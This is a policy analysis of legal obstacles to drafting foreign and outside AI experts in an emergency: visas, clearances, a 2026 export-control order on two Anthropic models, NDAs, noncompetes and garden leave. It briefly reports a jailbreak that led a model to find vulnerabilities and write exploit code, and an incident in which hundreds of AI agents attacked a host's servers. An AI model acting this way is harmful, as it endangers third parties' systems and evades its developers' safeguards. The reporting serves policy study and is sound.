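An H-1B holder already in the United States can start a new job when the petition is filed, but someone abroad needs an approved petition, then usually a visa from a consulate, then admission at the border. For a senior researcher, the O-1 is normally the best choice because it avoids the H-1B lottery and the $100,000 payment. As a hypothetical example, if lawyers took one week to prepare the petition, USCIS took three to decide it and the consulate took two to issue the visa, the expert would arrive after six weeks without delays. Consulates often order extra checks on people who work with sensitive technology, particularly Chinese citizens, and these can add weeks or months. Some experts may be unable to come at all because of their nationality, as a June 2025 proclamation suspended entry for most citizens of Iran and several other countries.

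Canadians in certain professions, including engineering and computer systems analysis, have a quicker option. With a job offer, they can apply for TN status at the border and may be admitted the same day. British and many other European citizens can usually visit for business without a visa for up to 90 days, but only for activities such as meetings, so they could discuss a failed model with its developers but not spend two weeks repairing it.

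In a three-day emergency, the expert would normally have to work remotely from outside the US. Work done entirely in another country does not require a US work visa, and a lab can hire the person as an overseas contractor. The lab would still have to check export controls and might refuse to let anyone handle its most sensitive systems from abroad.

### British nationality and visa rules

Britain is more open to foreign experts in government. Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work can take most civil service jobs, as can many Europeans with settled status, though some security posts are for British nationals only. Americans generally need an exemption. The AI Security Institute, the British counterpart to CAISI, has encouraged people who do not meet the standard nationality rules to apply anyway. Security vetting does not always require British citizenship. A Security Check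 usually requires about five years' residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting about ten, so a foreigner who has lived there for years may qualify, but a newly arrived American would struggle to.

British visas also tie people less closely to one employer. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa can usually do up to 20 hours a week in another eligible skilled job without a new visa application. Holders of the Global Talent visa, which is open to leading researchers, can work for almost anyone. A foreign AI researcher in London could therefore often start part-time work at a second lab as soon as both employers agreed.

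### What each US status allows

The table covers work in the United States and assumes that the expert has no dual citizenship.

| Status | Federal job | Security clearance | Work at a US lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Yes | Eligible | Yes, with no immigration filing |
| Permanent resident | Possible outside the competitive service; paid work usually requires seeking citizenship | Not eligible; limited access in rare cases | Yes, with no immigration filing |
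| Visa holder in the country | Seldom, except at the Defense Department or under an emergency exception; the visa must also allow it | Not eligible; limited access in rare cases | From almost at once to several weeks, depending on the visa |
| Person abroad | Unlikely in time; a contract for remote work is more practical | Not eligible; limited access is even less likely | On site, usually six weeks or more |

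## Export controls on foreign nationals' use of AI models

US export law restricts transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those who live and work in the United States. A lab could therefore break the law by letting a foreign researcher use its model, even if the researcher has a valid visa. Export law does not normally stop anyone from using a commercial AI model, but in June 2026 the government used it to bar foreign nationals everywhere from two of Anthropic's models, with about 90 minutes' notice.

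### Exports that never cross a border

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main export rules for civilian technology that could have military uses. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, or any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, called a *deemed export*. The rules treat a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

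A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Permanent residents therefore have the same freedom as citizens under export law. Students, scholars and technical experts on temporary visas are foreign persons, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

Technology is *released* when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or learns it through conversation or writing. The rules do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, so a foreign academic can safely discuss a published paper with a lab's engineers.

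A *licence* is the government's permission for an export that would otherwise be illegal. Most technology does not need one. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an export needs a licence often depends on the country as well as the item. A lab might need one to show a chip design to a Chinese colleague but not to a British one.

### Licence requirements for a single company

BIS can also require a licence for certain transactions by writing privately to one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

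Imposing this kind of requirement is much easier than getting a licence under it. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the regulation that Commerce used in June, officials also review applications with a presumption of denial, as the text published by BIS shows.

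### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defense against cyberattacks.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before any export of two of its AI models, "including deemed export", to any destination or foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic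 had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The requirement for Fable 5 did not change.

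On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The table shows who could legally use them until then.

| User | Mythos 5, from 12 June | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Fable 5, 12–30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents | Legal, but Anthropic had shut it off | Legal; access returning at approved institutions | Legal, but Anthropic had shut it off |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence required | No licence required | Licence required |
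| Foreign employees of approved institutions | Licence required | No licence required | Licence required |
| Other foreign persons | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required |

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Although the formal controls had ended, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

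In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

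### Stated grounds and reported motives

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how those services would get the models or what they would do with them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in certain countries.

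The better-known explanation involves a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about the problem the day before the order. Officials complained that Anthropic had refused to take the problem seriously, but a source close to the company denied this.

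The White House also told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any such threat.

When lawmakers asked Kessler about the Jassy call, he said that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. This is the strongest public account of the motive, because Kessler gave it to Congress under his own name. The call could still have prompted the evaluation.

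### What such an order would do to a surge

An order like this could disrupt all three deadlines for bringing in experts. In a three-day emergency, a foreign expert could not use the model before the deadline. An eighteen-day wait would take up nearly half of a six-week deadline. An expert needed within six months could probably wait, but only if the government lifted the order as quickly as it did in June.

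Visas and clearances mostly delay people who have not started yet, whereas this order also applied to people already doing the work. Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Something similar happened with Fable 5, whose safeguards were at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use it without a licence until the order ended. They could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, which may have helped because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so the order did not prevent a fix.

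Allies were not exempt either. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. If the jailbreak had been the start of a real emergency, British testers who already knew the system would have needed a licence to examine it again.

Whether citizens lose access depends on how they reach the model. A lab checks its employees' right to work when it hires them, so it could probably sort an internal team of 30 by immigration status within hours. It cannot do that for millions of customers. An American professor studying Fable 5 through an ordinary account lost access on 12 June along with everyone else.

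Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for indirect use, such as a coding tool that passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. A crisis team would therefore need to check its tools as well as its members. Otherwise, a foreign engineer could break the rules just by writing a report with an AI assistant that runs on a controlled model.

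Foreign experts might still be able to help without using the model themselves. In the power-grid case, a foreign specialist could design tests for a backdoor, have an American colleague run them, and study the results. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the June order applied to the models and did not mention individual outputs. But Rozenshtein argues that an output could itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Sharing a log of power readings would therefore be safer than sharing a working exploit.

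### The security argument and the objections

The government's strongest argument is that a dangerous capability cannot be taken back once it has spread. A foreign intelligence service might need only a few days with a powerful model to find vulnerabilities it could exploit for years. It could also train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, a private letter made sense, because a public consultation would have alerted attackers to the flaw before it was fixed.

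Anthropic disputes the danger. It found that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in a signed letter that the threat was overstated. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

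Much of the disagreement is about which capabilities the government should control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts controlling only new capabilities with controlling any dangerous capability, even one that other models share. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order is hard to justify under the narrower approach. The broader approach could justify it, but would also cover almost every frontier model.

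The legal objection is that using a model does not release the technology behind it. Users receive answers but never see the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

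These arguments are much weaker for people who handle model weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat the weights as the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign employee probably counts as a release. The law therefore applies most clearly to the foreign experts a lab would most need in a crisis, those who can examine a model's internals and repair it.

The order's scope also did not match its stated purpose, since the military-intelligence rule names specific countries but the order covered foreigners from every country. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter asking what evidence supported the order, whether Commerce had skipped a required consultation, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

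Commerce could have addressed much of the security concern with a narrower order that restricted public access but let Anthropic's existing staff work on the safeguards under extra monitoring. Employees can be spies whether they are foreign nationals or citizens, but the government accepted within two weeks that Anthropic's foreign staff could safely use the less protected of the two models.

### The rules since November 2026

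The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the main attempt to control model weights through a published rule. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Models with published weights were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury explained, though many accounts describe the announcement as a repeal.

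A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No published export rule now singles out frontier models or their weights. General prohibitions still apply. For example, a lab needs a licence to send abroad any item covered by the export rules if it knows the item is meant for Chinese military intelligence.

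The November rule mainly restricts advanced chips, including those going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. It also covers some related software and technology. A foreign expert might therefore be free to use a lab's model but need a licence to see technical details of the chips it runs on.

The rule also shows that BIS is willing to regulate remote access. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new policy as a significant exception to that advice. The policy covers access to chips rather than models, but BIS could still send another "is informed" letter about a model. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

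### Licences and trusted-partner lists prepared in advance

A lab would find it difficult to arrange a licence before an emergency because it usually does not need one. If BIS imposed a licence requirement during the emergency under the June regulation, the lab would have to apply then and overcome the presumption of refusal. It could keep a draft application with each expert's nationality, employer and proposed task, but this would save only the time spent on paperwork.

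A list of trusted partners is more promising. The June list approved whole institutions and their foreign employees, so nobody had to apply for each person. If Commerce had included METR, METR could have assigned any of its foreign staff to the work, including someone hired the day before. Commerce could agree on a list with the labs now and attach it to any future order. It could also draft a standard exemption for a lab's own staff and named outside experts who are diagnosing or repairing the model.

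Such a list would leave out independent researchers, who have no institution to put on it, and a list of US institutions would leave out the British institute. An exemption for one company's model would not cover another's. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the June list "at any time", so an expert could lose access again halfway through the work. Even experts with a permanent place on the list would still need any required visa or clearance, and the lab would not have to give them access to its model.

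Labs can make some preparations without the government. They could record which reserve researchers (outside experts who have agreed to help in a crisis) count as foreign persons, and update the record when someone's status changes. They could also give outside experts separate accounts that stay open when public access closes, and put someone on every team who could legally keep operating the model. That person need not be a citizen. For example, a Chinese researcher with a green card could have kept testing Fable 5 throughout the June order if Anthropic had kept an account open.

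## Nondisclosure agreements, noncompetes and garden leave

A contract with a current or former employer may stop an expert from helping even when immigration and export law allow it. Nondisclosure terms limit what the expert may say. A noncompete limits whom they may work for after leaving, usually for a set number of months. During garden leave, the employer keeps paying the expert but gives them no work, and they can't start another job until it ends. One contract often contains all three, and an employer can lift one while keeping the others. For example, a lab can let a researcher join CAISI immediately but still forbid them to describe how it trains its models.

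### What a former lab employee may reveal

Confidentiality terms typically cover almost everything an employee learns that the company has not published, and they continue after the employee leaves. Trade-secret law also binds people who never signed a contract. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A model's architecture, its training methods and the results of unpublished tests would usually qualify. The owner can sue anyone who wrongfully reveals them, and deliberate theft is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

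General skill is not a trade secret. In the power-grid case, an engineer who used to work for the model's developer could teach officials how to search for a backdoor, point them to published methods and criticise their tests. But the engineer would need permission to reveal that the developer had bought training data from an obscure supplier, even though that might be the most useful fact, because the Act has no general exception for emergencies.

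Federal trade secret law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer could therefore tell the Energy Department that the developer had known about the backdoor and lied to the grid operators. But the immunity does not clearly cover helping to remove the backdoor, so the engineer might be protected for only some of the answers given in a single phone call.

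Some laws also protect people who warn of danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain frontier-lab employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many engineers. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such disclosures can concern crimes, other legal breaches or dangers to health and safety, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains. Neither law was written to cover someone's work if, after reporting a danger, they spend three weeks helping to fix it.

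An agency that needs the engineer's inside knowledge has two better options. It can ask the developer for consent, which may take an hour if the developer wants the problem solved. If it has subpoena power, it can also compel the engineer to answer, since a private contract does not excuse anyone from a valid subpoena. But the developer could challenge the subpoena, and CAISI has no general power to issue one.

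Telling a rival lab is much riskier. Whistleblower laws seldom protect such disclosures, and the rival could itself be liable if it used secrets it knew the engineer had no right to share. The rival's lawyers might tell the engineer to stop talking.

| Information | To a government agency | To a rival lab |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and general skills | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trade secrets that suggest the owner broke the law | Allowed in confidence, to report or investigate it | Not protected |
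| Trade secrets that would only help with a repair | Needs the owner's consent or a legal order | Needs the owner's consent |
| Classified information | Only to people authorised to see it | Only to people authorised to see it |

### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement clause can bar someone from criticizing a company even when the criticism relies only on public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing vested equity. After journalists reported this in May 2024, the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

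Google DeepMind's British contracts caused a similar dispute in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had just resigned, published a clause that he said "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifelong restriction for new hires, but IBTimes UK reports that existing contracts remain unchanged.

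This matters in a surge because useful technical advice often includes criticism. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute asked a former DeepMind researcher whether a Google model was safe to leave running. Section 43J would probably protect a warning that the model endangered lives, but it is less clear that the section would protect an opinion that Google's safeguards were badly designed. Google's assurance to its staff makes a lawsuit unlikely, but a signed amendment would be safer because a later executive could reverse the policy.

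### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside experts also need people inside the lab who feel free to answer their questions. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made some of those people more cautious.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR staff and a Redwood Research employee work in its offices for six days to study what happened, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was their main technical contact.

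On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times. Investigators suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped METR. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

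OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company describes a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the letter the three had published, and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

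The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her having it. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source.

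The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and it may have legitimate reasons not to, since explaining a leak can make it worse. But without that detail, other employees cannot tell which conversations are safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes the dismissed researchers' letter, which asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

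A lab could prevent much of this uncertainty by writing one page of instructions for each visit, stating who may speak to the visitors, through which channels and about what. Anthropic did part of this when it gave METR staff employee-like access. It said employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Employees can follow this rule without guessing, but a visitor who needed to know the architecture would still have to ask for an exception.

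### What a visiting expert must sign

Before a lab shows a visitor anything confidential, it will normally require an agreement not to disclose the information or use it for other purposes. Most academics can accept this, but it is harder for someone who will return to a rival lab. Some contracts address the problem with a residuals clause, which lets visitors use general ideas they remember but not documents, code or exact figures. A frontier lab might refuse such a clause, since a single remembered idea about training could be very valuable.

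**Publication.** The agreement may also let the lab review what the expert writes. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed OpenAI's safety systems. Labs have secrets to protect, but others may need the results quickly in an emergency. For example, if a visitor finds the backdoor in the power-grid model, operators elsewhere need to know how to look for it. The agreement could give the lab 48 hours to remove specific technical secrets, without letting it block the conclusions or delay an urgent warning.

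An expert on loan may also need their usual employer's approval to publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind has a stricter internal review process and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. If a DeepMind researcher invented a detection method during a surge, that process could hold up its publication unless DeepMind had agreed otherwise beforehand.

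**Inventions.** Employers commonly own what their researchers invent, and a lab the researchers visit may claim the same invention. Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford University, had promised to assign his inventions to Stanford, in a contract with the words "agree to assign". He then went to a company called Cetus to learn a technique for copying DNA, and to get in he signed a visitor's agreement with the words "do hereby assign", which transferred the rights immediately. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business, over HIV tests based on the work. The courts held that the visitor's agreement had taken effect first, and Stanford lost in the Supreme Court in 2011.

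An expert called in urgently is unlikely to notice the difference between those two phrases. The US government can also claim inventions by its own staff, including part-time consultants. The employer, the host and the expert would do better to agree in advance who will own any new tool, and that all of them can use it for safety work.

**Classified work.** A person who has seen classified information must protect it for life unless the government declassifies it, whereas a company's secrets eventually become public or lose their value. People with access to compartmented intelligence also agree that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit any writing that might contain it for prepublication review. The agency has up to 30 working days (about six weeks) to respond.

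The penalty for skipping the review can be severe even if no secret gets out. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. An AI professor who spent one week on the satellite leak could face a review of every later paper that touched on how models infer secrets from public data. Some experts will reasonably decline those terms, which is another reason to give compartmented access to as few people as possible.

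### Where noncompetes apply

Noncompetes are less of an obstacle in the United States than their reputation suggests, because most frontier labs are in California. The state does not enforce them against employees, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) explains. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a founder who sold a start-up to a lab could still be bound. The ban also does not let current employees work for a rival in their spare time.

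The Federal Trade Commission tried to impose a similar ban nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. It opened a public inquiry into noncompetes the same month, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). State law therefore still governs noncompetes, and it varies widely. A 2025 Florida law allows noncompetes of up to four years, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026).

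In Britain, an employer can enforce a noncompete only if it can show that the clause is reasonable. According to Mondaq's *Non-Compete Clauses In The UK*, the clause must protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and go no further than that interest requires. The law sets no maximum length and does not require the employer to pay the former employee while the clause applies. The Department for Business and Trade says that a typical clause lasts about six months, and that courts would accept one longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases.

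A noncompete should rarely stop anyone from working for a government, because it restricts work for a competing business, and neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute sells AI models. The same usually applies to a testing nonprofit, but the risk increases if the nonprofit sends the expert into another lab. Some clauses forbid helping a competitor "directly or indirectly", which might cover a former DeepMind researcher who went with METR to repair an OpenAI model.

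An English court could find such a clause unreasonable if the task were short and concerned only safety. The researcher might not want to test that, because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Department for Business and Trade is concerned that fear of being sued leads workers to obey clauses that are probably invalid. A former employer could remove that fear with a two-line email, but someone would have to find the right person there and ask for it.

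### Why garden leave reaches further

Garden leave restricts people more broadly than a noncompete because they are still employees, and contracts usually forbid employees to take another job without permission, even with an employer that does not compete with the current one. A researcher with a six-month noncompete and no garden leave could start at the UK AI Security Institute the day after leaving a lab. With six months of garden leave instead, the researcher would need the lab's consent or have to wait until the leave ended.

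Noncompetes can delay even people who change industry. The founder of Fuse, an energy start-up, told The Irish Times that its chief technology officer, Greg Wilk, had his 18-month noncompete reduced to six months of garden leave because he was moving to a different field. An AI expert with the same six-month wait would miss all but the longest deadline in a crisis.

DeepMind is the most important example among the frontier labs. TechRepublic reported in April 2025 that DeepMind kept some departing employees from joining rivals for six months or a year. Some senior researchers had a full year of paid garden leave, during which they could not take any other role. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect legitimate interests. Its concern about rivals is reasonable, since Nolan reports that 60% of the researchers and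 advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The concern is much weaker for someone who wants to spend six weeks at a government institute.

People on garden leave are still employed by their lab, so US conflict-of-interest rules might keep them from working on its models in a surge. They might otherwise be ideal recruits, because they know the newest models, draw a salary and have no work duties.

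The table shows where an expert could work, assuming that no other barrier applied. Duties of confidentiality continue in every case.

| Position | Government agency | Testing nonprofit | Rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Needs leave or permission | Needs leave or permission | Needs permission |
| On garden leave | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Has left, with an enforceable noncompete | Usually free | Usually free, unless sent to a rival lab | Has to wait |
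| Has left a California lab | Free | Free | Free, with the exception for sellers of a business |

### Reform in Britain

For a decade, British governments have considered limiting noncompetes without passing a law. They asked for evidence in 2016, held a consultation in 2020 and promised a three-month cap in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). The November 2025 working paper asked for views on a time limit, a complete ban, a ban for people below a certain salary, and that same salary-based ban combined with a three-month limit for everyone else.

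Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), supported the combination in February 2026. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop noncompetes from hindering recruitment by start-ups and growing companies, according to LBC's *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. He did not say which option the government would choose. The Budget later that month did little to clarify the government's employment law priorities, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

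Unlike most workers, almost all leading AI researchers would earn more than any likely salary threshold, so the combined option would leave them with noncompetes of up to three months. A ban limited to recruitment by start-ups would not help a researcher who wanted to join Anthropic, and a government institute does not need such a ban.

A ban could even make a surge harder if employers replaced noncompetes with garden leave. The working paper predicts that some would, and Mondaq reports that some companies adopted longer notice periods and garden leave after the 2023 proposal. The CMA's response to the government, *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, lists paid notice and garden leave among the more targeted alternatives. This is sensible for most workers because they are paid while they wait. But a DeepMind researcher who could previously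 have joined the AI Security Institute immediately might then have to wait months.

The founders who lobbied Burnham also complained about long notice periods and garden leave, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*, so the new law may cover both. If it does, Parliament could let people on garden leave work for a public body during an emergency while still bound by confidentiality. This would cost employers little, since they would already be paying them not to work.

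### Permissions an employer could sign in advance

A lab or university could sign a crisis release with an expert without waiting for new laws. This short agreement would suspend certain restrictions when a named agency or lab asks for help. It should be a contract rather than a company policy, because a company can change its policy on the day of the crisis.

The release would name the expert and the places where they could work, and suspend any noncompete, garden leave or ban on outside work for a fixed period, such as 60 days. It would normally leave confidentiality obligations in place. If the employer were willing to share some of its secrets, it could list separately which ones and with whom. For example, DeepMind might let an employee tell the AI Security Institute, but not OpenAI, about its methods for detecting backdoors.

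Employers will probably want the right to refuse, since they may need the same people. But a release that the employer can withdraw for any reason would be of little use to the agency. One compromise would let a lab hold back up to half of its named experts but require it to decide within 12 hours, with silence counting as consent. The agency could then plan on getting at least half of the named experts.

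An expert who leaves a job temporarily needs to be able to return to it. Federal law protects the civilian jobs of military reservists and, since 2022, of reservists who work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. No general law does the same for outside AI experts, so the employer would have to promise leave by contract. The contract should say who pays the expert, whether health insurance continues and whether time away counts towards promotion. It should also say whether company shares keep vesting, because continued vesting could prolong a conflict of interest.

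**Protection from retaliation.** An expert may reach a conclusion that embarrasses their employer or one of its partners, so the release should bar the employer from punishing them for honest advice given through approved channels. The OpenAI dispute suggests that the release should also name those channels. An employee with a written instruction to use a particular messaging system, and a record of who approved each disclosure, would be in a much stronger position than one relying on a conversation with a manager.

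**Mutual waivers.** Two labs could agree to lend each other experts in an emergency. Each would promise not to sue over information that a visitor unavoidably learned, as long as it was used only for the repair. That limit would be hard to enforce. If Lab B released a better model six months after its engineers had helped Lab A, Lab A could not easily tell whether they had copied its methods. Borrowing staff from METR or a university would often be simpler, because neither builds competing models.

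### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and frontier labs compete for customers and researchers. A mutual waiver is unlikely to break this law by itself, since it gives workers more freedom to move, but terms that lawyers add to it could.

A lab that lends engineers to another lab may fear that the other will hire them, and ask for a promise not to recruit them. An agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can be a crime if it isn't part of a genuine joint project. In 2010, Google, Apple and four other companies settled with the Justice Department over promises not to approach each other's employees. A narrow promise, such as one that covers only the visiting engineers and lasts only for the visit, may be lawful if the cooperation depends on it. Agreeing on a common daily rate for experts would also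 be risky, because it could amount to fixing wages.

The labs would also have to control what their staff discussed, because sharing the input that triggers a backdoor would help both companies repair their models, but sharing release dates, prices or plans for the next training run could help them avoid competing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends defining any joint safety work narrowly and leaving each company to make its own commercial decisions. It cites as a model a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of threats. That statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development.

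Agreements to slow down AI carry much more legal risk than lending an engineer does. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat them as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports on a lawsuit that already accuses four companies of coordinating in this way. A crisis waiver should be in a separate document from any pacing agreement, so that a challenge to one does not delay the other.

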